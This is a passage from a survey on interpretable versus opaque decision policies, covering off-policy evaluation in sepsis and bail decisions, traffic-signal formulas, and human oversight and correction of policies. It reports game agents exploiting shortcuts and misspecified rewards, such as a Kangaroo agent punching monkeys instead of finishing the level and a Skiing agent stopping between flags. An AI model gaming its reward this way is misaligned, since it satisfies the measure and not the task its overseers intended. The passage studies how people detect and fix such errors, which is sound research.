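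Sutton's argument is strongest when human features replace the raw observations. More data and computing can then reduce search loss, but they cannot recover information that the features omit. AlphaGo, KataGo and the current Stockfish avoid this limit because their networks receive the full position alongside the human features. They can also learn to ignore unhelpful features. An interpretable policy can't take the raw input as well, because that input would affect its decisions in ways people can't interpret, as a residual does in a concept bottleneck.

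## What does the trade-off look like in medicine, courts and traffic control?

In a game, researchers can compare a readable policy with a neural network by letting each play 100 episodes, but hospitals and courts cannot try out untested policies on patients or defendants. Researchers instead estimate a policy's return from records of doctors' or judges' past decisions, a method called off-policy evaluation. The error in these estimates is often larger than any plausible difference in return between an interpretable policy and an opaque one.

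### Estimating return from other people's decisions

The basic method, inverse-propensity weighting or importance sampling, gives each past case a weight. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, write it like this, in slightly different notation:

```
estimated return = (1/N) · Σ w_i · R_i

w_i = product over all decisions in case i of
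      π_new(action taken | state) / π_old(action taken | state)
```

N is the number of cases and R_i is the outcome of case i. π_new is the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action, and π_old is the probability that the doctors would. If the new policy always picks a single action, a case counts only when every recorded decision matches the policy's choice. A matching case counts for more when the doctors were unlikely to make those decisions.

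Suppose 3,200 patients each went through five decisions, and each time the doctors had a 50% chance of doing what a decision tree would do. Each patient then has a 1 in 32 chance of matching the tree on all five, so about 100 patients match, each with a weight of 32. If 80 of those 100 survived, the estimated survival rate is 80 × 32 / 3,200, or 80%. But chance could easily produce 110 matching patients with 88 survivors, which would raise the estimate to 88% even though the survival rate among matching patients is still 80%.

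A common remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by N, which gives 80% in both cases. The estimate still depends on only about 100 patients, so its standard error is 4 percentage points. If a neural network would achieve 82% survival, and a different 100 patients match it, the two-point gap is smaller than the standard error of either estimate. Reducing the standard error of the difference to one point would take records of about 100,000 patients.

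Longer treatments make the problem much worse. With 13 decisions instead of five, only one patient in 8,192 would match. The method also assumes that the records include everything that affected both the decision and the outcome. If doctors give a drug mainly to patients who look very ill, and the records omit how ill they looked, the drug will seem more harmful than it is.

### Setting bail with two facts

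Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant on a promise to return or to set bail, which many defendants cannot pay. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, studied 165,000 such cases, all for nonviolent offences. They fitted a logistic regression that predicts missed court dates from age and past missed dates, then scaled and rounded its coefficients into points:

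| Age | Points | Past missed court dates | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | One | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | Two | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | Three | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | Four or more | 10 |

One possible policy is to release everyone with fewer than 10.5 points. A 40-year-old who has missed two court dates has 10 points and is released, while a 22-year-old who has missed one has 12 and must post bail. Jung and colleagues estimate that this policy would release 84% of defendants, compared with the judges' 69%, and that the share who miss a court date would rise only from 13.3% to 13.6%. A random forest using 64 features gave almost the same results across the range of thresholds. Feature loss and form loss therefore both appear very small, at least relative to that forest.

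The comparison with judges can't be confirmed directly from the records. Jung and colleagues used the real outcome where the policy and the judge agreed, and a statistical model's prediction where the two disagreed. At least 15% of all defendants had bail set by the judge but would be released under the policy. If these defendants missed court ten percentage points more often than the model predicts, the overall rate would rise by at least another 1.5 points, five times the reported increase. Judges may have had good reasons for setting bail that the records omit, although the conclusions held up when Jung and colleagues tested for such hidden information. The comparison between the points and the random forest is probably more reliable, because prediction errors affect both in similar ways.

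### Predicting an outcome is not choosing an action

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, learned an even shorter rule for predicting whether someone will reoffend within two years:

```
if age is 18-20 and sex is male:              predict yes
elif age is 21-23 and prior offences are 2-3: predict yes
elif prior offences are more than 3:          predict yes
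else:                                         predict no
```

On data from Broward County, Florida, rule lists learned by the CORELS algorithm were about as accurate as random forests and COMPAS, a proprietary risk tool. CORELS uses branch and bound, as *SPOT* does for policies. It usually finds the best list within seconds and proves within about ten minutes that no better one exists. The best list is the one with the lowest score on a measure like Rudin's, which adds a penalty for size to the training errors, so search loss is zero by that measure.

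Angelino and colleagues warn that these models only predict and cannot be used to make policy, because they do not describe cause and effect or include the consequences of mistakes. A policy has to account for what each action would change. In explaining their method, Jung and colleagues describe two hypothetical defendants who illustrate this. The first has an 80% chance of missing court if released and a 30% chance if the judge sets bail. The second has a 90% chance if released and a 70% chance with bail. The second defendant is the greater risk, but bail lowers the first defendant's chance of missing court by 50 percentage points and the second's by only 20. An accurate risk score would rank the second defendant first, which is the wrong order for a court that wants to use bail where it has the most effect.

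Both groups tested their rules only on past records. Courts do use risk scores, but human judges still make all the decisions, as *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) stresses in its study of one score, the Public Safety Assessment. The return therefore depends on how judges respond to the score as well as on its accuracy.

### Treating sepsis

Sepsis, an infection that causes organs to fail, is the most studied medical case. Doctors must repeatedly decide how much intravenous fluid to give and how much vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The best-known learned policy is the AI Clinician of 2018. Its developers used reinforcement learning on intensive-care records to recommend treatments, and estimated that the policy would improve survival. They revisit it in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies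 for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019).

Gottesman and colleagues, who include three of the AI Clinician's developers, showed how unreliable such estimates can be. They trained a similar policy that chose among 25 combinations of doses every four hours. Only about 25 of the 3,855 test patients had received exactly the treatment the policy would have chosen. Those patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched the treatment of only 167 patients.

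One standard estimator ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above all the others. The only patients whose care matched that policy had needed neither treatment, so they were less ill to begin with. The choice of features also mattered a great deal. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients' measurements into 100 clusters and trained a policy on the cluster numbers. When they repeated the clustering from different random starting points, the new policies chose the same treatment as the original only 26% of the time.

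Other researchers have built interpretable policies for treating sepsis. *Individualized fluid administration for critically ill patients with sepsis* (Zhang, Zheng and Liu, 2020) derives decision rules for giving fluids from the records of 208 hospitals. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (Kumar, Saran and colleagues, 2026) reports high "treatment accuracy". If that means agreement with recorded treatments, the doctors themselves would score 100%, so a high score cannot show that the policy improves on their decisions.

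Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, compared readable and opaque policies on the same records. They fitted decision trees to predict what doctors do, then built a policy that gives each patient the most common treatment for similar patients. Another version chooses at random among the three most common treatments, in proportion to how often doctors use them. The reward is 100 for survival and −100 for death, so each estimated return implies a death rate. The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted patients that would give an equally reliable estimate.

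| Sepsis policy | Estimated return | Implied deaths | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | 71.6 | 14.2% | 2,297 |
| Trees, most common treatment | 74.1 | 13.0% | 64 |
| Trees, three most common treatments | 75.1 | 12.5% | 629 |
| Neural network, conservative Q-learning | 67.3 | 16.4% | 6.5 |
| Neural network, deep Q-learning | 89.3 | 5.4% | 1.7 |
| Random treatment | 97.9 | 1.1% | 1.6 |

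By these estimates, choosing treatments at random would prevent more than nine deaths in ten, which is absurd. The estimate for deep Q-learning rests on about as little data as the one for random treatment, so the table can't be used to tell whether the networks are better or worse than the trees. The estimates for the trees are more believable, although the middle half of 50 repetitions for the simplest version ranges from 66.8 to 82.9, which includes the doctors' result.

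The evidence was stronger for rheumatoid arthritis, where the tree-based policy reduced estimated disease activity by 1.8 points per treatment stage, on a scale where the threshold between low and moderate disease is 10. Its effective sample size was 406, compared with between 3 and 7 for the neural networks. But the trees are easier to evaluate because they stay close to what doctors already do, and a neural network that copied the doctors' most common choices would have the same advantage.

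A more recent policy, OVISS, recommends when to add vasopressin to norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor. *ABC’S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, reports that following the policy was projected to reduce the odds of death by 19%. According to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, the policy favoured adding vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, while doctors waited until 0.37. These results also come from past records.

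Randomised trials can avoid the problem, and they tend to test simple policies. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a trial that assigns hospitals to start vasopressin when the combined dose of all other vasopressors reaches either 0.1 or 0.4. Each policy is a single threshold that staff can remember, and doctors may depart from it when a patient needs something else.

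### When the reward measures the illness

More data does not remove every source of error. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, used the records of 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea to train policies that choose drugs to prevent clots. The reward was based mainly on disability after three months. Rhee evaluated the policies with fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a separate model to predict a fixed policy's return and keeps cases where the doctor and the policy chose differently. The learned policy appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0069, and by 0.0101 when the reward also penalised early deterioration. The larger result was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0002).

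But disability after three months depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. Rhee therefore predicted each patient's outcome from information recorded before treatment, and rewarded the policy only for outcomes better than predicted. After Rhee corrected both parts of the reward this way, the improvement fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant. Rhee estimates that the correction could also hide about a quarter of any real treatment effect, which is too little to explain a fall of three quarters.

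Rhee also found that the learning algorithms' own value estimates were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation. An opaque policy judged by its algorithm's own estimate could appear far better than a readable one without helping any more patients.

### Searching for the best policy tree

Distillation needs an expert worth copying, and for many medical decisions nobody knows whether a trained network is good enough. Athey and Wager's *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2017) describes an alternative that looks for the small tree with the largest estimated benefit. It starts by giving each person a score Γ, an estimate of how much treatment would help. For a yes/no treatment, the usual formula is

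```
if treated:      Γ = m1 − m0 + (Y − m1) / e
if not treated:  Γ = m1 − m0 − (Y − m0) / (1 − e)
```

Here m1 and m0 are the outcomes a model predicts with and without treatment, Y is the real outcome, and e is the person's estimated chance of being treated. Suppose a patient has predicted survival chances of 0.6 with treatment and 0.5 without, and a 25% chance of receiving it. If the patient is treated, Γ is 0.1 + 0.4/0.25 = 1.7 if they survive and 0.1 − 0.6/0.25 = −2.3 if they die. These scores average 0.1, the true benefit, if the prediction of 0.6 is right, though neither means much by itself. The score is "doubly robust" because, given enough data, its average is correct if either the predicted outcomes or the treatment probabilities are correct.

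*Exploring the heterogeneous impacts of Indonesia’s conditional cash transfer scheme (PKH)* defines the best tree as the one that maximises the average of (2π − 1)Γ, where π is 1 for people the tree would treat and 0 for the others. The search covers every tree of the allowed depth. After fixing the top test, it can find the best tree for each side separately. With 200 possible tests, there are about 80,000 combinations for depth 2 and 32 million for depth 3, which is why these trees are usually shallow. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) explains that Athey and Wager also proved limits on how far the chosen policy can fall short of the best one in its class. These limits do not cover how much a larger tree or a network could add.

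Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, used policytree, a software package for this search, on 2,415 patients. Their tree of depth 2 chose between norepinephrine alone, adding vasopressin and adding epinephrine. A tree usually performs better on the patients used to choose it than on new ones, so they repeatedly fitted trees to four fifths of the patients and evaluated them on the rest. The estimated treatment effects were uncertain. Adding epinephrine appeared to lower the death rate by 9.7 percentage points, but in a second database of 568 patients the estimate was a rise of 0.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 26 points to a rise of 28. Zhang, Han and colleagues present their tree as a summary of how effects vary, not as a rule for doctors to follow.

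### Controlling traffic lights

Traffic engineers can test policies in a simulator, so they can compare readable controllers with neural networks directly. At each step, a controller chooses a phase, a set of movements through the junction that get a green light together. Liao, Mei and Zhang (2025), in *SymLight*, searched for short formulas that give each movement a priority. The controller adds up the priorities of the movements in each phase and turns the highest-scoring phase green. One of the formulas it found is

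```
priority = LI · DI²
```

LI measures how full the incoming lane is. DI is the share of the junction's vehicles that are in that lane and close enough to get through on one green light. Suppose the two north–south lanes have LI values of 0.4 and 0.2 and DI values of 0.3 and 0.1, while each east–west lane has an LI of 0.3 and a DI of 0.2. Both directions have the same total LI and the same total DI, but north–south scores 0.038 and east–west 0.024. The formula therefore gives priority to one long queue over two medium ones.

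The table gives average travel times in seconds on two single junctions in Hangzhou and a grid of junctions in Los Angeles.

| Controller | Form | Hangzhou 1 | Hangzhou 2 | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxPressure | Hand-written rule | 121 | 139 | 588 |
| MPLight | Neural network | 120 | 123 | 578 |
| TinyLight | Small neural network | 103 | 121 | 490 |
| π-Light | Learned program | 92 | 119 | 446 |
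| SymLight | Learned formula | 90 | 119 | 410 |

SymLight also had the shortest travel times on the other three road networks tested, but the fact that it is a formula may not be the main reason. The search for formulas optimised average travel time directly, while most neural controllers learn from local substitutes such as the queue length at one junction. That choice of reward may explain some of the neural controllers' longer travel times, and a neural controller trained on travel time might do better.

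*Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distilled neural controllers into formulas. A language model proposed formulas, and the search kept those that scored best on a combination of travel time and agreement with the neural controller. The table covers 35 combinations of road network and traffic for each kind of neural controller. A positive change means the formula's travel times were shorter.

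| Neural controller copied | Average change in travel time | Cases where the formula was at least as fast | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLight | +11.5% | 17 of 35 | 71% |
| FRAP | +11.8% | 24 of 35 | 63% |
| MPLight | +0.5% | 21 of 35 | 73% |
| TinyLight | −8.4% | 21 of 35 | 64% |
| EcoLight, keep or switch phase | −18.1% | 15 of 35 | 84% |

Results varied widely around the averages. The CoLight formulas were slower than the network in more than half the cases, so their average lead comes from a few large gains. The TinyLight formulas were at least as fast as their network in most cases but sometimes much slower. The EcoLight formulas agreed with their network most often but still lost the most time, because small mistakes about when to switch accumulated. When Xie and colleagues selected formulas for agreement alone, travel times were on average 14% worse than the networks', compared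 with 13% better when they selected for travel time alone.

The search also picked formulas partly by their performance on the traffic used for these comparisons, which favours the formulas. But on other traffic in the same road networks, the results were similar for CoLight, FRAP and MPLight, and the TinyLight formulas lost only 4.5%.

All of these results come from the CityFlow simulator. Liao and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 5% of North American junctions with signals use adaptive control, and most others run on fixed timings or simple responses to sensors. Formulas would be easier to install on the cheap hardware at existing junctions. At one Hangzhou junction, the FRAP network needed 183,676 arithmetic operations per decision, while the formulas that replaced it needed 80 on average.

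## Do interpretable policies help people find and fix errors?

An interpretable policy may be worth using despite a lower return if reading it helps people catch errors they would otherwise miss. The best-known evidence that reading a policy can help in this way comes from Pong.

### The Pong agent that followed its opponent

Delfosse and colleagues distilled their SCoBots into decision trees and inspected the tests behind individual moves. In Pong, the agent was largely ignoring the ball, and in one frame the deciding test compared the height of its paddle with that of the opponent's.

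This strategy works because the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues found a 99.6% correlation between the heights of the paddle and the ball over 100,000 frames of random play. The paddle may even be a more reliable guide than the ball, because the ball flickers on the screen. An agent that follows the opponent scores well, so the problem can't be detected from its return.

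Delfosse and colleagues checked their reading of the tree by making the opponent invisible but leaving it playing as usual. Both the SCoBots and neural networks trained on pixels dropped to the level of random play. Saliency maps of those networks could look the same whether a network tracked the ball directly or inferred its position from the opponent's paddle. In both cases, the maps could highlight the ball and both paddles, as they had here, and suggest sensible play.

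Delfosse and colleagues repaired the policy by deleting the opponent from the object list and retraining. The new agent averaged 17.5 points in the normal game, about the same as the old agent's 17.2, and could also play against an invisible opponent. An extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball also stopped agents from relying on the opponent. It sped up early training too, with agents hitting a winning shot about every 820 steps instead of every 2,230.

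The tree contributed a hypothesis. Hiding the opponent also exposes the error in an opaque network, but someone first has to think of hiding it. Watching the agent play would probably not have suggested the idea, because in the normal game following the opponent looks much like following the ball. Marton and colleagues similarly found that their grid-world tree followed the wall instead of looking for the goal. In both cases, the readers knew the task well enough to notice an odd test in the tree, and they confirmed their suspicion by changing the environment.

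### Rewarding the right goal in Kangaroo

In Kangaroo, the problem was the reward. According to the game's documentation, a mother kangaroo has to climb to the top floor, where monkeys are holding her joey. She also earns points for punching monkeys, so agents learned to stay on the bottom floor and punch them. They scored fairly well but did not complete the level.

Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for moving left on alternate floors, moving right on the others, and climbing. They could write it in a few lines because the object list gave the kangaroo's position. Agents trained with this reward completed the level every time.

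They also scored more points, averaging 4,050 compared with 2,777 for the unguided agents. Punching monkeys was therefore not the best strategy, and part of the original failure was search loss. The new reward may not explain the whole improvement, since the researchers also removed some features and actions.

Kangaroo is weaker evidence than Pong that reading a policy helps, because anyone watching the game can see that the kangaroo never leaves the bottom floor. The repair also needed readable features but not a readable policy. The same reward could have been used to train a neural network on pixels, as long as software supplied the kangaroo's position during training.

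A correction can also introduce a new error. In Skiing, where the agent must pass between pairs of flags on its way downhill, Delfosse and colleagues first added a reward based on the distance to the flags. The agent learned to stop between them. They fixed this by adding a reward for speed.

### When the game changes

The Pong result left open how many other agents rely on shortcuts. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced a tool for testing this, with 50 variations of 16 Atari games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) expanded the set to more than 200 variations and compared agents with people. Most of the changes make a game easier. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, all the cars stop. In Frostbite, the drifting ice blocks that the player jumps across line up and stay still.

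The comparison with people covered 15 games, with one variation of each. The paper gives the number of participants as 128 in one place and 134 in another. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and the altered version for another 15. People's scores rose on 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly on Bank Heist and clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed.

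The neural networks did worse on most of the altered games. Even IMPALA, the most robust network, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15. Colour changes did not affect agents that worked from object lists, as expected. The tree-based SCoBots lost less than 30% of their performance on nine games, but all the object-based agents did much worse on most of the gameplay changes.

The gap between people and agents is probably smaller on a typical variation, because Blüml and colleagues chose changes that hurt most agents and that they expected people to handle. People also played the altered version last, so practice may explain some of their improvement. Neither the choice of changes nor practice explains why an agent that can cross a busy road struggles to cross one where the cars have stopped.

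A small drop in performance also doesn't guarantee a high score. In a wider test on 17 games, the SCoBots lost the smallest share of their performance, about 20%, but IMPALA still scored higher on average than human experts on the altered games.

Later tests have found the same weakness. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote Atari games from scratch so that researchers could change things the older tool could not, such as the positions of the ladders in Kangaroo. Neural networks trained on 15 of the rewritten games did worse under most changes, including simplifications. The paper warns that some changes alter the best strategy, so a lower score does not always mean that the network had learned a shortcut.

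These tests suggest that readable features and a readable form do not prevent shortcuts. If the opponent always follows the ball during training, a tree can learn to rely on the opponent's position instead of the ball's, just as a network can. The tests also let researchers find errors without reading the policy. The rewritten games run so fast that an agent can train on 100 million steps from pixels in under an hour, so researchers can try hundreds of changes to the games and see which ones make an opaque network fail. Reading the policy is most useful for errors that nobody has thought to test for.

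### Correcting a concept, a feature or a rule

A person who finds an error can correct the value of a concept, the list of features, or the rule that uses them.

In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues corrected concept values in a model that grades arthritis in knee X-rays. The model first predicts concepts such as bone spurs, then computes a grade from them. Replacing the predictions for two concepts with the true values reduced the typical error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The true values came from the data set's labels, so the experiment simulated an expert who never makes a mistake. The same kind of correction can help a policy, as it did for Zabounidis and colleagues' robots.

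Correcting a concept requires someone who knows its true value before the policy has to act. A radiologist may have time for this, but nobody can do it for a game that needs several decisions a second. The rest of the policy must also use the corrected value properly, and it may not if it relies on information leaked through the original value.

This method also cannot fix an error like the one in Pong, because there was no wrong value to correct. The agent had the opponent's exact position but used it for the wrong purpose.

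Removing a feature fixes that kind of error, but it usually requires retraining. It also works only if the remaining features do not carry the same information. If Delfosse and colleagues had deleted the opponent's height but kept the distance between the two paddles, the agent could still have followed the opponent. The task must also be possible without the feature. An agent can ignore colours in Pong, but in Ms. Pac-Man it needs them to tell which ghosts are dangerous.

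Editing the rule itself can avoid retraining. Suppose a Pong policy has learned the shortcut in its simplest form:

```
if paddle_y - opponent_y > 5:      move up
elif paddle_y - opponent_y < -5:   move down
else:                              stay
```

Replacing "opponent_y" with "ball_y" in both tests gives the sensible three-line policy from the opening section. The edit is easy because the program is short and its features have clear names. In a tree with hundreds of tests, "opponent_y" could appear in dozens of them, each with a threshold fitted to the opponent's movements. Removing the feature and retraining would probably be easier than editing those tests.

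Kohler and colleagues designed INTERPRETER, the method behind the Pong program with six tests, to make such edits practical. It distils a network into a tree whose tests use either one feature or the difference between two, then merges redundant branches and writes the tree as "if" and "else" statements in Python. It also ignores features that never change, such as the positions of the ladders in Kangaroo. In Seaquest, this reduces the list of features from 172 numbers to 54.

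Kohler and colleagues report that experts could edit the programs to correct misaligned behaviour in Atari games. Programs with 64 nodes consistently did at least as well as the networks on six of eight Atari games, but they failed to control two of the simulated robots, Walker2d and Hopper.

People can fix an error in a policy without having found it themselves. In Bastani and colleagues' simplified Pong, a solver found the starting position from which the decision tree could lose, and being able to read the tree helped only with the repair.

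An edit can also make a policy worse. When a language model revised Ahmed and colleagues' Atari programs, the revised programs scored below the best earlier program in most games. *Kintsugi* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests every edit before accepting it. Its policies are collections of readable rules. A language model studies failed episodes and proposes a change to a specific rule. In one example, an agent in a household game repeatedly tries to put an object inside a closed cabinet. Under the proposed rule, the agent opens the cabinet first.

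The system accepts an edit only if it passes two checks:

- The agent must succeed more often on cases like the one that failed. An equal success rate is enough if the agent improves in some other way chosen beforehand, such as wasting fewer steps.
- The agent must do no worse on a protected set of other cases, such as putting objects into containers that are already open.

The finished rules succeeded in all 134 household test games without using a language model during play, compared with 39.5% for a language model playing without the rules. On a shopping task, the rules succeeded only 52% of the time. The results show that automatic editing can work well when good tests are available. They provide little evidence about human oversight, because a language model read the rules rather than a person.

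### Tests with people

In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) asked 15 people to predict the actions of three cart-pole policies: a decision tree, a rule list and a simplified neural network. Each person traced each policy through five states. Participants finished significantly faster with the tree and the rule list than with the network, and rated them more interpretable and more usable.

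The comparison understated how hard the network was to use, because Silva and colleagues had removed its non-linear functions and limited its weights to two possible values to make the arithmetic easier. When participants saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up.

But following a policy is easier than judging it. Participants did not have to find mistakes, and the tree made few, averaging 499.5 out of a possible 500. On LunarLander, a harder task, the same method produced a tree that blended its branches smoothly and scored 98. Converting it into an ordinary readable tree reduced the score to −88. A study on that task would have been a better test of oversight, because participants would have read a policy that played badly.

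The more recent study by Qian and colleagues, in which 50 people traced a tree for Ms. Pac-Man, has a more basic problem, which is that the four questions listed for participants can't be answered using the tree in the paper. The tree begins by testing feature 13, but the questions give only features 2, 4 and 12. The tree's features also have small values such as 6.81, while the values in the questions are mostly in the thousands.

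The questions do fit a tree in an earlier paper, Qian and Zhao (2025), *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*. In the second question, features 12, 4 and 2 are about 6,893, 765 and 6,188. These values are below the earlier tree's thresholds of 14,173, 2,305 and 6,695, so the tree chooses action 7. Participants therefore probably read the earlier tree, in which case their answers are not evidence about the newer one. They also traced only trees, so the study cannot show that trees are easier to understand than other types of policy.

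*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) came closer to testing whether people notice errors. In its experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used either two or eight features, and its weights were either visible or hidden. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting its estimates. But seeing the weights made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

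This is the strongest evidence against assuming that transparency improves oversight. People became better at predicting the model but worse at catching its mistakes, so tracing tasks are a poor substitute for tests of error detection. The result may not hold for policies, however, because participants judged individual predictions as they arrived, whereas the people who found the Pong shortcut could study the tree for as long as they liked. Transparency could distract people during use and still help them inspect a policy beforehand.

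Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, studied people working with a machine in Minecraft. Explanations of the machine's policy made people more aware of what it was doing. This awareness helped novices work with the machine, although the explanations also gave them more to process. Experts performed worse with explanations because the attention the explanations required outweighed their benefit. A readable policy can therefore reduce a team's performance even if the policy itself earns no less return.

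### How many errors do readers find?

The Pong case shows that reading a policy can reveal an important error that neither return nor saliency maps had revealed, but it does not show how often this happens. The readers had designed the system, knew the game and could run new experiments to check their suspicions. A hospital manager reading a treatment policy might have none of these advantages. We also don't know how many errors the same readers missed, and the failures of tree-based agents on altered games suggest that there were more to find.

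None of the four user studies directly measured whether interpretable policies help people find and fix errors. Silva and colleagues tested whether people could follow a policy, as did Qian and colleagues. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues studied price predictions, and Paleja and colleagues measured teamwork. Ringer and Tokic, who used the number of leaves as a stand-in for readability, say that controlled user studies are still necessary.

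Researchers could test this directly by planting known errors in a set of policies. Some reviewers would get the readable policy, while others would get only recordings of its behaviour and the ability to alter the environment. The researchers would then count the errors each group found and the correct rules it reported as errors. The second count matters because a reviewer who objects to every unfamiliar rule will find all the errors but also remove much of what makes the policy good.

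Such a study would need to be much larger than Silva and colleagues'. Suppose each reviewer examines one policy, and reading it raises the chance of finding its planted error from 40% to 60%. By the usual statistical standards, the researchers would need about 95 reviewers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

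## How can people and machines come to share features?

A person can correct how a machine uses a feature only if the machine has that feature and it means the same thing to both of them. If the feature is missing, the person may be able to teach it. People can also learn from a machine when it has found something useful that they don't know.

### A push that a robot misreads

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee across a desk. Its owner sees the cup passing over a laptop and pushes the arm to one side. A robot that learns from pushes typically gives each possible path a cost, which is a weighted sum of features, and takes the cheapest path. After a push, it compares the features of the two paths:

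```
new weights = old weights − α · (features of pushed path − features of planned path)
```

α sets the size of the adjustment. If closeness to the laptop is one of the features, the push lowers its value, so its weight rises and the next path goes around the laptop. But suppose the robot's only feature is height above the table, and the push happens to lower the arm a little, cutting the total height along the path from 10 to 8. If α is 0.1, the weight on height rises by 0.2. The robot then carries the cup lower but still over the laptop.

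Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, catch such errors by checking how efficient the push was. The robot calculates the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. Someone who wanted a lower path would have pushed more or less straight down, so a much harder push suggests that the person cared about something else. The robot's confidence that its features explain the push is

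```
confidence = k / (2λ · (strength of push² − strength of gentlest push²))
```

where k is the number of dimensions in which a person can push and λ reflects how much people avoid effort. If the push has a strength of 5 and the gentlest equivalent is 4.9, the squares differ by about 1. If the gentlest equivalent is 1, they differ by 24, so confidence is about 24 times lower. When confidence is low, the robot barely changes its weights. In one example, a person pushed a real arm to keep a cup upright, but the arm's only feature was distance from the table. The ordinary method produced an unsteady, oscillating path, and the new method kept the path smooth.

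The check can fail when a known feature is correlated with the missing one. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide the arm while keeping it away from their bodies, which the robot had no feature for. Some of the paths also avoided the laptop, which it did have a feature for. From one such path, the robot inferred that the person cared about the laptop. Combining all the demonstrations lowered its confidence again, so varied examples help.

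A puzzling push may also be unrelated to features. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) found that people made unnecessary corrections at a rate of 9.8% with a competent robot and 2.0% with a less competent one. They also withheld needed corrections from the less competent robot more often (11.3% against 2.8%), which leaves a robot with less to learn from.

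### Teaching the missing feature

A robot that lacks a feature could ask for complete demonstrations of the task and learn from the raw measurements. But a single path around a laptop fits many explanations, including a liking for curved paths. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, have the person teach the feature separately:

1. When a push leaves the robot's confidence below a threshold, the robot asks for help.
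2. The person records several "feature traces". For the laptop, each trace starts with the robot's hand directly above it and moves away until the distance is comfortable. The feature should be near 1 at the start, fall along the way and end near 0.
3. A small neural network learns to give earlier points in a trace higher values than later ones.
4. The robot adds the network's output to its features and uses it to reinterpret the original push.

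A few traces provide a lot of training data because every pair of points in a trace gives a comparison. The traces averaged 39 points, and a trace of that length has 741 pairs. Ten such traces give 7,500 comparisons, including those that match the traces' starts with each other and their ends with each other.

Bobu and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm, with closeness to a laptop, a table or a person as the missing feature. In all three tests, the robot learned preferences closer to the true ones than a neural network trained on demonstrations did, even though the demonstrations contained more data. Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught the same features in a simulator. Their features were less accurate than an expert's, but still led to better results than expert demonstrations on the real arm.

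The researchers had made the task easier. They told participants which feature to teach, and they supplied the pushes that set its weight. The network also picked up accidental correlations when it received both positions and orientations, so they gave it only whichever was relevant. A real owner would have to work out which feature was missing, and might not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort. In a longer version of the work, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), people taught every feature from scratch. The method still beat learning from demonstrations most of the time, but the results were less clear when novices did the teaching in simulation.

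The new feature is a neural network, so its output might depend on something other than "closeness to the laptop", even if the person gives it that name. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vase that stood on the laptop during training. If the laptop later moves and the vase stays, the feature may keep measuring closeness to the vase. A robot that treats every unexplained push as a sign of a missing feature would then learn a second laptop feature, and perhaps a third. The paper's method first checks whether an existing feature is wrong. If so, it retrains that feature on generated examples with the objects in new positions.

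### Measuring whether features match

Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, review more than 100 papers and propose a general definition of a shared representation. The robot's features should include everything that matters to the person for the task and leave out everything else. They should also be easy to learn from the person and possible to explain. Most of this goes into one score:

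```
alignment = − min over F of Σ ‖F · φ_R − φ_H‖² − λ · (number of robot features)
```

φ_R and φ_H are the values of the robot's and the person's features in the same situation, and the sum runs over all situations. F turns the robot's features into estimates of the person's using only weighted sums, which keeps the translation easy to learn. The last term penalises extra features because they invite accidental correlations.

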